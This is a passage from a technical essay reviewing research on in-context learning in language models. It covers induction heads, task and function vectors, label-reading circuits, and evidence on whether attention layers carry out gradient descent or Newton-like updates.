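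However, fixed weights don't prove that a model can't learn something new from its context, since the model can still respond very differently to a passage depending on what came before it. Another commenter saw no evidence that activations are inherently less capable than weights, and imagined a network that would update a state as large as a trained model's weights as it read. At GPT-3's rate of about 2.4 million stored numbers per token, a million tokens would leave more than two trillion keys and values, compared with 175 billion weights, so size alone is not the obstacle.

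There is also some theory on this side. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) builds on a result that, in a simplified transformer, context has the same effect as changing some of the network's weights. It extends the result to every position in the text and to deeper, more realistic layers, and checks it on simple regression tasks. But this doesn't show that the change is useful, since a page of nonsense also changes what the network computes.

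Byrnes accepts that a large enough state could in principle imitate the weights of another learning system, and that changes to the state as the model reads more text could imitate the weight updates. He doubts that training would ever find such a solution, and expects that running it would take many orders of magnitude more computation than running the learning system directly. Neither he nor his opponents give a calculation in the discussion. One commenter told him that his claim sounded like a guess about what a forward pass can do, which seems fair.

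One commenter in the discussion cited an experimental paper, *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents*, in which a transformer trains on records of another agent's learning and then adapts to new control tasks. Byrnes replied that a student can overtake its teacher's early performance simply by having seen the teacher's later, better play. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat a video game boss, and then does it in two, has learned how to beat the boss rather than how to learn. He proposed ending the records well before the teacher has mastered the game and checking whether the student goes on to outperform everything in them. The commenter at first thought that a graph in the paper showed this, then agreed that it did not.

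Another reader trained a small recurrent network to imitate the upper confidence bound algorithm on slot-machine problems of 50 rounds. The network kept learning successfully up to round 100. This is a modest but real example of a network with fixed weights continuing a learning process beyond the length it trained on. The process is very simple, since the algorithm only has to keep a count and an average for each machine and doesn't have to form any new ideas.

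Another objection was that the same argument, made ten years earlier, would have ruled out models that can do eight hours of a programmer's work, since programmers must learn unfamiliar code as they go. Byrnes answered that a human has to learn to do this work, but a model that has read billions of lines of code does not, just as a person who had read code day and night for a century could do it by recombining what they already knew.

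That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to test on ordinary models, because almost any success could be attributed to something in the training data. Vintage models would make it easier to test. Claude Shannon published the founding paper of information theory in 1948, so researchers could give a textbook on the subject to a capable model whose training text ends in 1930, then set it problems that the book doesn't solve. The model would have no information theory from its training to recombine. Talkie's one-line programs are too weak a result to settle the question.

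Byrnes granted that learning from context can imitate a small number of weight updates, and he did not conclude that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence. When a reader asked whether he meant only models trained to imitate text, he admitted he had mixed several claims together, then extended the main one to models later trained by trial and error. His argument doesn't cover proposals to write what a model learns from its context into its weights, since the weights would then change.

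The experiments on grammar books and word grids partly fit his view. In both, models made little use of an unfamiliar system beyond what the examples showed directly. But the word grids are also a small counterexample, because the models did much better once the prompt explained the structure, as a textbook would. Nobody has yet shown at what point between a 16-word grid and a whole field of science such explanations stop working.

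### New concepts and the mathematics of autumn 2026

In the same discussion, Byrnes made the bolder claim that a closed system of language models could not come up with useful new concepts and get them into its own weights. One commenter disagreed, pointing to a recent system whose method resembled human progress in mathematics. Byrnes declined to argue the point, saying that time would tell. But he noted that the system relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, while human mathematicians had made progress for thousands of years without such a checker.

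Seven months later, on 6 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture and a version that Lean can check, according to *The Mathocalypse*, a post that month by the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the most difficult problems in computer science. Aaronson reports that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. The post also covers OpenAI's proof that L = BPL, which means that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory.

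This is strong evidence that models can do more than rearrange what people have already thought of. If the construction doesn't count as a new concept because it combines known ones, then a lot of human mathematics doesn't count either. But a proof that a model writes down isn't evidence for or against the second half of Byrnes's claim, which was about getting new concepts into the weights.

The proofs also don't isolate in-context learning. Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture in 2002, and researchers have written about it ever since, so a model trained on the mathematical literature would already have learned most of the relevant concepts. Any further training on mathematical problems may have made this kind of search easier. A system could also find a correct proof without learning from context, by making thousands of independent attempts and having a program reject the wrong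 ones.

To measure how much the context contributed, researchers would have to compare the full run with others in which the same model lost its earlier notes or had notes from a different problem. They could also give the finished proof to an older model, whose training ended before the proof existed, and ask for a further theorem that depends on the new construction. That would be close to Byrnes's textbook experiment, but with one new idea in the context instead of a whole field.

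## Which parts of the network do the adapting?

Researchers have traced much of a prompt's influence on a model's predictions to particular attention heads. A head is one of several copies of the query, key and value steps that each transformer layer runs in parallel, each with its own matrices. GPT-3 has 96 heads in each of its 96 layers. At each position, a head adds its output to the list of numbers there, which later layers can use.

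### Induction heads

The best-understood kind is the induction head. It works together with a head in an earlier layer, and the pair continues a sequence that has already occurred in the text. Take the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for a token. The earlier head adds to each position a record of the token just before it:

| Position | Token | Record added by the earlier head | Match for the current token, A |
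|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | no |
| 2 | B | "follows A" | yes |
| 3 | C | "follows B" | no |
| 4 | A | "follows C" | no |

At position 4, the induction head computes its query from the current token, A. Its keys come from the records, so the query scores highest against position 2. The head then copies the value from position 2, where the token is B, which makes B more likely as the next token. The two heads must be in different layers because one uses the other's output. The procedure works for any A and B, including pairs that never appeared together in training, so the link between them comes entirely from the prompt.

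Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that heads like these produce most of the in-context learning in large models. They counted a head as an induction head if, on a repeated string of random tokens, it attended to the token that should come next and made that token more likely. In a model with 13 billion weights, some heads that passed this test also matched text by meaning. One matched a sentence with its French and German translations. Another worked on lines like "July bird: 0" and "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the line has a month or a colour, and an animal or a fruit. When the model had to number a new line, this head put about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines of the same type.

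### Evidence from training and ablation

To measure in-context learning without choosing particular tasks, Olsson and colleagues compared losses at two positions in a text:

$$\text{score} = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss at the $t$-th token. The score is normally negative, because more context makes the 500th token easier to predict, and a wider gap means that the model gets more out of the extra context.

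They followed 34 models through training. In those with more than one layer, the gap widened abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, from under 0.15 to about 0.4, and then stayed there. A gap of 0.4 means the model typically gives the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gives the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better at completing "Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

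Two changes that occur together may share a cause, so Olsson and colleagues also intervened. They altered the architecture so that each key could include some of the previous token's key, a step the earlier head normally performs. One-layer models, which otherwise form no induction heads, then developed the gap too, and deeper models developed it sooner. They also tried ablation, disabling parts of a trained network to see what it can no longer do. Disabling the induction heads in small attention-only models removed almost all of the gap.

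Olsson and colleagues had only correlational evidence for large models, with no ablations and only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. They acknowledged that models might learn at this point to combine heads across layers in general, which would produce induction heads and many other mechanisms at once. Ordinary transformers also contain MLPs, the parts of each layer that process every position separately, and these make ablations harder to interpret. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), disabling the strongest induction head in small open models impaired copying, but disabling the MLP in the same layer impaired it about as much or more.

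A more basic difficulty is that no head can copy "Lima" from the capitals prompt at the start, because the word appears nowhere before the answer.

### Task vectors and function vectors

For prompts like that one, the model seems to condense the demonstrations into a compact description of the task. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, showed this by moving the description from one run of the model to another. Suppose the prompt is "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →" and the answer should be "Yellow". Their procedure has three steps:

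1. Run the model on the demonstrations followed by a dummy question, "Plum →", and save the list of numbers at the last arrow after one of the middle layers.
2. Run the model again on "Corn →" alone, with no demonstrations.
3. When this second run reaches the same layer, replace the numbers at the arrow with the saved ones, and let the remaining layers finish.

The saved list is the task vector. Because it comes from a question about plums, it can't simply contain the answer for corn. Across 18 tasks and seven models, this procedure kept 80 to 90 per cent of normal few-shot accuracy, while the models reached 10 to 20 per cent without the vector. Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector that conflicted with the prompt. In the prompt's demonstrations, the correct answer was the last item in a list, but the vector came from prompts where it was the first. The model gave the first item 78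 per cent of the time.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced a similar vector to individual heads. For each task, they averaged each head's output over correct prompts, which gives $\bar{a}_j$ for head $j$. They then ran the model on a prompt $\tilde{x}$ with shuffled answers, replaced one head's output with its average, and measured how much the probability of the right answer $y$ rose:

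$$\text{effect}_j = p(y \mid \tilde{x},\, a_j := \bar{a}_j) - p(y \mid \tilde{x}).$$

They kept the ten heads with the largest effects out of GPT-J's 448. They summed those heads' average outputs to get the function vector for the task, then added it at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. The table shows average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and past tenses.

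| Model | New prompt | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | No demonstrations | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-J | Shuffled answers | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | No demonstrations | 8.2% | 83.8% |
| Llama 2 70B | Shuffled answers | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures cover only questions the model could answer with ten proper demonstrations, so they measure how much of its few-shot ability the vector restores. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase of the form "The word x means", GPT-J gave an antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent with it.

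The effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added the vector in late layers, which suggests that later layers perform the task and the vector only triggers them. A vector for capitals, for example, doesn't need to contain the fact that Lima is the capital of Peru. This is almost exactly what we would expect from task recognition. But the experiments mostly used tasks the models would have known from pretraining, so they could hardly have shown anything else.

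How the model forms the vector is less clear. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of the demonstrations. In simple word-mapping tasks, *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) finds that a function vector is close to a sum of smaller vectors, one per example, and that attention gives more weight to examples that settle which task is meant. This is a little like the Bayesian account, in which each demonstration adds a term to the log odds.

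### Which heads few-shot accuracy depends on

By 2023 there were two candidates for the main mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared them in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They ranked every head by how strongly it behaved like an induction head and by how much it contributed to function vectors. In seven models, the top 2 per cent on the two lists had no heads in common, and in the other five they overlapped by 5 to 15 per cent. But heads near the top of one list tended to rank high on the other.

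This correlation had probably misled earlier researchers. When Yin and Steinhardt disabled the top induction heads, few-shot accuracy fell by more than when they disabled random heads. They then repeated the test but spared any induction head that was also among the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling the remaining induction heads lowered accuracy only slightly more than disabling random ones. Disabling function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

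On the position-based score, by contrast, induction heads mattered more in models with more than 345 million weights, though the difference shrank with size. The score and few-shot accuracy therefore measure different abilities, which explains much of the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same split in newer designs, which add layers during training or run the same layers repeatedly.

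The comparison somewhat favours function-vector heads, because Yin and Steinhardt selected them for their effect on few-shot tasks but selected induction heads for how they attend to random tokens. Testing on separate tasks reduces this bias but doesn't remove it. It is also debatable whether a head that does both jobs should count as only one type.

Many function-vector heads had been induction heads earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt speculated that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex function-vector one. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested how much models need that first stage. They trained models with a billion weights and excluded from the loss every token that an induction head could have predicted, which was 31.7 per cent of the text. The resulting model was 66 per cent less accurate than an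 ordinary one at repeating random tokens, and its induction heads were fewer and weaker. On 34 few-shot tasks that required more than copying, however, it averaged 19.5 per cent, compared with 20.6 for the ordinary model. When no demonstration had the same answer as the question, it scored 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1.

Its position-based score got worse during training, while it acquired these few-shot abilities. The score seems mostly to measure copying, which helps a lot in ordinary text because such text is so repetitive. Some induction heads survived, so the experiment doesn't prove that few-shot learning can develop without any. But it makes it seem much less likely that the abrupt change Olsson and colleagues saw is the origin of in-context learning in general.

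Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, studied what induction heads contribute when the task is to choose a label. In models with up to 34 billion weights, they separated heads that favour the whole set of allowed labels from heads that favour the right label over the others. Induction heads ranked high among the first kind but only about average among the second. This makes sense if each label in the prompt follows a colon, because a head that attends to what followed earlier colons will find all the labels, and the match doesn't indicate which one is right.

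### A circuit for new labels

To choose the right label, a head would have to match on the meaning of the text before it. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found heads that do this in three models with three to four billion weights. Their prompts labelled sentences with arbitrary words, so that a complaint about a restaurant might be "bar" and a pleasant evening "foo". In Qwen3-4B, the main steps are as follows:

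1. About 20 heads in the middle layers copy the type of each sentence, such as "complaint", to the label that follows it. The label's position then holds both the type and the label.
2. At the new sentence, two heads work out its type.
3. About 90 heads in the upper layers match this type against the types stored at the labels, and copy the labels that match.

Gao and Gao call the heads in the third step readers and describe them as induction heads that match on a class instead of a token. To test this, they exchanged parts of the activations between prompts that differed in one respect. Swapping the labels affected the answer through the values at the label positions, while changing a sentence from one type to the other affected it through the keys. No single reader was essential, but disabling 20 together roughly halved the odds in favour of the right label, while disabling 20 random heads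 had almost no effect.

The model also has a signal for whether any label has occurred twice. Without a repeat, the readers put most of their attention on the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. This may partly explain why a second example of each class helps so much. The model found the right label about 20 per cent of the time with one example per class, 60 to 80 per cent with two, and 96 per cent with six.

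The circuit also helps explain the flipped-label results. Gao and Gao compared prompts using the natural label words with prompts in which those words were swapped. This let them divide the model's preference for one answer into a part that follows the demonstrations and a part that follows the words' meanings. The figures are differences in log probability, and a positive number in the last column means the model gives the flipped answer a higher probability.

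| Qwen3 model | Follows the demonstrations | Follows the words' meaning | Preference with flipped labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 1.07 | 1.10 | −0.03 |
| 1.7B | 1.72 | 1.58 | +0.14 |
| 4B | 2.87 | 2.52 | +0.35 |
| 8B | 3.90 | 2.85 | +1.05 |

With flipped labels, the two parts push the model's answer in opposite directions, so it falls between the old rule and the new one. The smallest model gives the two answers about equal odds, and the largest gives the flipped answer odds of nearly three to one. All four models have the same kinds of heads. The demonstrations already have an effect in the smallest model, but the meaning of the words cancels it out. This is evidence against Wei and colleagues' conclusion that the ability to override pretraining appears only in large models.

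### What was in the weights beforehand

Wessel (2026) argues in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* that examples mostly strengthen a computation that the weights already provide. The task uses three-word patterns in which the third word repeats either the first or the second. After "dog cup dog" and "sun hat sun", "pen box" should continue with "pen". *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) had described a circuit for this, mainly in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. Some attention heads turn the words into variables, others continue the pattern of variables, and a third group retrieves the word that the next variable stands for.

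Wessel followed the circuit in smaller models as the number of examples grew. When the rule was to repeat the first word, Gemma 2-2B scored 17 per cent with one example and 99 per cent with ten. Largely the same heads contributed throughout, but their contributions grew up to eightfold. Inserting the outputs of 16 heads from a ten-example run into a prompt with no examples raised accuracy from 1 to 56 per cent. A function vector raised it to 86 per cent, but only to 13 per cent when Wessel disabled the heads that retrieve the word.

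To some extent this had to be so, because the weights are fixed and any machinery the model uses must have been there before the first example. The dispute between recognition and learning is therefore about how much the prompt adds. In Wessel's task, the examples have to indicate which of two simple rules applies, and a vector taken from other prompts can do that instead, which is close to recognition. In Gao and Gao's task, the weights supply a way of storing and looking up pairs, but the pairing of "foo" with pleasant sentences exists only in the activations, so the model is learning in the sense described earlier, by filling in the blanks of a known task.

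This learning is also limited. Gao and Gao tested classes that the model did not clearly represent, such as whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, and no number of demonstrations helped. When they wrote an artificial class signal into the label positions and the question, accuracy rose from 50 to 71 per cent. So the lookup could work, but the model's own representations had given it nothing to match. Llama 2 may have failed on Li and colleagues' disguised texts for the same reason.

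Gao and Gao's account covers two classes, up to 12 demonstrations and models of at most eight billion weights, a small fraction of GPT-3's size. The task-vector experiments mostly used answers of about one word. None of this work explains how a model uses the definition of an invented word, or how GPT-3 predicted points on a line. In the line task, the right number is usually not in the prompt, so copying an earlier answer would not produce it. The model has to compute some estimate of the slope and intercept from the pairs it has read.

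## Does the model run a learning algorithm such as gradient descent?

GPT-3 predicted points on a line with falling error. A model could do this by fitting a slope and an intercept to the pairs in its prompt, as a statistics program would. Several research groups have asked whether transformers do something like this during the forward pass, and whether they do it by gradient descent, the method used to train them. The best evidence comes from small networks that were never trained on text.

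### Networks trained only on regression

Garg, Tsipras and colleagues (2022), in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?*, trained a transformer with 9.5 million weights on random functions of the form

$$y = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \cdots + w_{20} x_{20}.$$

Every training prompt used new coefficients $w$. Each prompt listed random inputs with their outputs, and the network had to predict each output from the pairs before it. Like Hochreiter and colleagues' recurrent network, it could predict accurately only by inferring the function from those pairs.

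The natural comparison is least squares, the standard method, which chooses the coefficients that give the smallest total squared error. With no noise, 20 examples are enough to determine 20 coefficients, so least squares makes no errors once it has 20 examples. The network's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40, on a scale where always answering zero gives an error of 1.

The network had found a fairly general method that broke down well outside the range it had trained on. It can't have reached such a low error by remembering functions from training. It had seen 32 million of them, but the best match among that many would still give an error of about 0.2. It also wasn't just looking up similar examples, because its error after 40 examples was only 0.004 even when they all came from one region of the input space and the question usually came from another. But tripling the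 size of the inputs raised the error to 0.58, whereas least squares would still have been exact.

Garg and colleagues got similar results with other kinds of function. On small decision trees, a network trained for the task had an error of 0.12 after 100 examples. Gradient boosting had an error of 0.62, or 0.31 when they simplified its inputs. The comparison somewhat favors the network, because it had trained on millions of trees of exactly this type, while gradient boosting is a general-purpose method.

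Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, tried to identify the method networks use to learn functions with eight coefficients in context. With fewer than eight examples, many sets of coefficients fit perfectly, so different methods can predict different outputs for the next input. The predictions of their main network, which had 16 layers, closely matched those of the version of least squares that picks the smallest coefficients. They matched a single gradient step or an average of the nearest examples much less well. When the researchers added noise to the outputs, the network behaved like ridge regression, which penalises large coefficients, and the penalty that fit best was the optimal one under Bayesian statistics for that amount of noise.

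The best match also changed with depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more were closest to least squares.

A network whose answers match the exact formula's could still be running gradient descent, because gradient descent that starts from zero and runs for long enough reaches the same smallest coefficients. Akyürek and colleagues therefore also used probes, which are small separate networks trained to read a chosen quantity from the activations. On problems with four coefficients, a probe could recover the sum of each input times its output at around layer 7, and the fitted coefficients at around layer 12. That order makes sense, because both gradient descent and the exact formula need the sum first. But Lepori and colleagues'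 experiments with word grids showed that a model can hold information it barely uses, and a probe doesn't measure whether the model uses the information. Akyürek and colleagues called their probe evidence preliminary.

### One attention layer as one gradient step

Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a much simpler way for a transformer to do this. The idea is easiest to follow with one input number and one coefficient $w$. The loss over $N$ examples is

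$$L(w) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(w x_i - y_i)^2,$$

and one step of gradient descent changes $w$ by

$$\Delta w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i - w x_i)\,x_i.$$

If $w$ starts at zero, the prediction for a new input $x$ after this step is

$$\hat{y} = \Delta w \, x = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\eta}{N}\, y_i \,(x_i x).$$

The last expression is also the output of an attention layer without softmax, the step that converts scores into weights that sum to 1. The key is $x_i$, the query is $x$, and the value is $y_i$ times the constant $\eta/N$.

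Suppose the examples are (1, 2) and (2, 4), and $\eta/N$ is 0.1. Gradient descent gives a new coefficient of 0.1 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 1.0, so it predicts 3.0 for an input of 3. The attention layer multiplies the query 3 by the keys 1 and 2 to get scores of 3 and 6, and its output is 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.0. The layer makes the same prediction without computing the coefficient separately.

The true answer is 6, so one step goes only halfway. For the model to take a second step, the first layer must also subtract the part of each example's output that the first step already accounts for. The second layer then works on what remains.

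| Layer | Outputs still to account for | Attention output for input 3 | Prediction so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 4 | 0.1 × (2×3 + 4×6) = 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 1 and 2 | 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.1 × (0.5×3 + 1×6) = 0.75 | 5.25 |

These are the predictions that ordinary gradient descent would make as it moved the coefficient to 1.0, 1.5 and 1.75.

The construction needs each position to hold an input together with its output, but a normal prompt puts them in separate tokens. An earlier layer can join them, much as the first head in an induction pair adds a record of the previous token. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a two-layer network on separate tokens and found that it did as well as one step of gradient descent, not two. Shortly before it reached that level, its first layer began to depend strongly on neighbouring tokens, which fits with this layer joining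 the pairs.

The construction shows what is possible, but training might still produce something else. When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of this simplified attention on regression problems, it made almost the same predictions as one gradient step with the best step size. After rescaling, its weights also nearly matched the construction. On inputs larger than those in training, it made the same kind of errors as the gradient step. This is very good evidence that the trained layer performs a gradient step, although such a simple layer has few alternatives. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that the layer can't do better than this step.

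The match is looser for more realistic networks. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer. Von Oswald and colleagues could match them only with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step so that the error falls more evenly in all directions. For a five-layer network, this meant tuning ten numbers. That is very few, but the match is less convincing than if the method had been fixed in advance. The match also weakened when they restored softmax, which real language models use to convert attention scores into shares. A single head could no longer match one gradient step, and two heads came closer without matching it exactly.

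Later theory supports some kind of adjusted gradient descent. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a proof by Ahn and colleagues that the best transformer in their setting performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, meaning a step rescaled to suit the data.

### Faster methods

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that gradient descent is too slow to explain what transformers do, and that a version of Newton's method fits better because it also uses the curvature of the loss (how quickly its slope changes).

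In the example above, the exact coefficient is the sum of the products of inputs and outputs (10) divided by the sum of the squared inputs (5). Newton's method can find 1/5 without dividing, by starting from a guess $m$ and repeatedly replacing it with $2m - 5m^2$. If the first guess is 0.1, the coefficient $10m$ goes from 1.0 to 1.5, then 1.875, then 1.992. Gradient descent goes from 1.0 to 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and needs eight steps to reach 1.992. Each round of Newton's method replaces twice as many gradient steps as the round before.

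Fu and colleagues compared the predictions from successive layers of trained transformers with those from successive rounds of Newton's method. They found that the predictions matched consistently, with each middle layer corresponding to about three rounds. The transformers could also handle data on which gradient descent performs poorly because the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others.

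Fu and colleagues disagree with von Oswald and colleagues less than the algorithms' names suggest, since GD++ also corrects for curvature. In both accounts the network improves an estimate layer by layer, faster than plain gradient descent would. A commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that a transformer can imitate only as many gradient steps as its layers allow. If Fu and colleagues are right, depth is less of a limit than that argument implies, at least in linear regression, because a few layers can achieve as much as a great many gradient steps.

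Other researchers have extended these ideas to classification. *How Well Can Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?* (2024) covers logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes. *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025) proposes that transformers with ordinary attention may learn to classify by kernel gradient descent, in which a similarity function replaces simple multiplication of inputs.

### Training on the next item in a sequence

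All of these networks were trained on problems laid out as examples and questions, which pushed them towards learning from examples. Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, used a training method closer to that of language models. Their networks read sequences of vectors and learned to predict each next vector. In the simplest case, each vector was the previous one multiplied by a matrix, plus a little noise, and every sequence had its own random matrix.

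The trained networks appeared to fit a matrix $\Phi$ of their own to each sequence as they read it. The objective that von Oswald and colleagues found them minimising was

$$L_t(\Phi) = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert s_{t'+1} - \Phi s_{t'} \rVert^2,$$

where $s_t$ is the vector at step $t$. In words, it is the total squared error that $\Phi$ would have made in predicting each vector so far from the one before it. The network keeps its estimate of $\Phi$ in its activations and starts again with each sequence. Von Oswald and colleagues call this process a mesa-optimiser, a term from AI safety for an optimisation process that arises inside a trained model and may have an objective of its own. Here the inner objective is closely related to the outer one, since both measure errors in predicting the next vector.

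A single layer of simplified attention again carried out one gradient step almost exactly. In a six-layer network, von Oswald and colleagues replaced the 3,200 weights of each head with a formula containing 16 numbers and lost very little accuracy. They also tested standard transformers with ordinary attention and MLPs. The error of a seven-layer network fell over the sequence almost exactly as the error did for seven steps of a method they had derived theoretically, which combines gradient descent with rescaling. They had tuned that method to predict as well as possible, not to resemble the network, so this match is more convincing than the earlier one with GD++.

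Von Oswald and colleagues then gave the seven-layer network ordinary regression problems, with inputs and outputs alternating, although it had never trained on any. Its error rose briefly at the start, then fell as it read more examples. They traced the rise to the first layer, which joined every vector to the next one and so paired each output with the unrelated input that followed it. In the capitals prompt, this would be like treating "Paris" as a question and "Japan" as its answer. Language models sometimes show a similar early rise in error. When they trained a special separator to go between the examples, the network's predictions improved considerably.

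This shows that predicting the next item can be enough to produce a learning algorithm inside a network. But the data made such an algorithm almost unavoidable, because every sequence had a new matrix, which the network could not have memorised, and least squares is close to the best possible method for such sequences. Ordinary text also varies from one document to the next, but no single equation describes how each word follows from the last. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledged that their sequences were far from language and that the idea needed more work outside this controlled setting.

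### Fine-tuning without changing the weights

In *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (2022), Dai, Sun and colleagues made the claim directly about language models. They described in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, in which the demonstrations affect the model much as a few steps of training would.

Their argument starts from the same simplified attention. They split the output of a head into a part that comes from the question and a part that comes from the demonstrations:

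$$W_0\, q + \sum_i v_i\,(k_i^{\top} q) = \Big(W_0 + \sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q.$$

Here $W_0$ is the head's effect without demonstrations, and the sum runs over the demonstration tokens. This sum of products of values and keys is the temporary weight matrix that Irie and Gershman described. A gradient step on a matrix also adds a sum of products, each of an error and an input, so Dai and colleagues called the values "meta-gradients" and the whole sum a weight update.

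The two sums have the same form, but in gradient descent the first factor has to measure an error. In the worked example it was $y_i - w x_i$, which shrinks toward zero as the predictions improve. In an attention head, the value is the token's vector multiplied by a trained matrix, and the algebra doesn't require it to measure an error.

Dai and colleagues also tested two GPT-style models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights, on six classification datasets. They compared prompting a model with up to 32 examples to fine-tuning it on the same examples. They fine-tuned only the matrices that produce keys and values, and went through the examples once, in the same order as in the prompt. Dai and colleagues listed the use of the same examples, their order and the effect on attention among the properties the two methods share, although they had built these into the comparison.

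The measurements are better evidence, but they are modest. Prompting also corrected 86 per cent of the questions that fine-tuning corrected in the smaller model, and 89 per cent in the larger one. Some of this overlap is to be expected, because prompting was usually right anyway. On one set of film reviews, the smaller model with prompting got 92.7 per cent of all questions right, and 91.8 per cent of those that fine-tuning had corrected. Fine-tuning did much worse than prompting on these reviews, with 73.9 per cent right, only slightly more than the 70.5 per cent the model scored with neither method.

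Dai and colleagues also compared the directions in which the two methods changed the output of attention, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The average similarity was 0.19 in the smaller model and 0.23 in the larger, while random changes scored about zero. The two methods' changes are therefore somewhat alike, but two ways of improving at the same task could easily be this similar without using the same algorithm.

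### Objections from real models

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguished the claim that some set of transformer weights can carry out gradient descent on the examples in a prompt from the claim that models trained on ordinary text do so. The regression studies support the first claim, but their networks were trained on the same type of problem used to test them, which is not how language models are trained.

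Shen and colleagues also object to the hand-built weights in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. In a model of Llama's dimensions, more than 99.99 per cent of the numbers in the key and query matrices would be zero, and real Llama weights are nowhere near that sparse. This objection is not very strong, because a network could do the same calculation in rotated coordinates, where hardly any weights would be zero. Their stronger objection is that the constant $\eta/N$ depends on the number of examples, while the weights are fixed before the model sees the prompt. The construction does not explain how one set of weights would adjust the step for both two examples and fifty.

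They also argued from the order of the examples. Ordinary gradient descent averages the errors over all the examples before each step, so their order makes no difference, but in-context learning is often very sensitive to it. This rules out an exact match with that form of gradient descent, but not with a version that takes the examples one at a time. In that version later examples can count for more, much as they did in Kossen and colleagues' tests with mixed labels. Shen and colleagues included such a version in their tests on a Llama model with seven billion weights, and they report that in-context learning and gradient descent differ in their sensitivity to order.

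In further comparisons on Llama, prompting and fine-tuning changed the model's output probabilities differently, and the comparison varied with the dataset and the number of demonstrations. Shen and colleagues concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. Their results are strong evidence against the claim that prompting works like fine-tuning. They bear less on the possibility that a language model fits a small inner model in its activations, as von Oswald and colleagues' networks did, because training such an inner model need not resemble fine-tuning the real weights.

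However, that possibility is still vague for language. In the regression studies, the inner model is a set of coefficients and its loss is a squared error. It is not clear what the inner model or its loss would be for the capitals prompt, where the examples only have to show which fact to give. A network trained only on regression also never has to work out which kind of task it faces. Gradient descent is a more plausible explanation of how GPT-3 predicted points on a line, but least squares, Newton's method or a cruder estimate could also produce falling errors.

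### Context as a change to the weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, took a different approach and did not assume simplified attention. They looked at a transformer layer as a whole, in which attention passes its output to an MLP. Let $a$ be the output of attention for the question alone, $a_C$ its output when the context is there as well, and $W$ the first matrix of the MLP. Then

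$$W a_C = (W + \Delta W)\, a, \qquad \Delta W = \frac{W(a_C - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2}.$$

Multiplying $\Delta W$ by $a$ confirms this. The factor $a^{\top}a$ cancels the denominator and leaves $W(a_C - a)$, which is exactly what the context added. So the MLP computes the same thing whether it receives the context through attention or receives only the question and has its weights changed by $\Delta W$. The change has low rank, meaning it is much simpler than a matrix of its size could be. Here it has rank one, because it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row.

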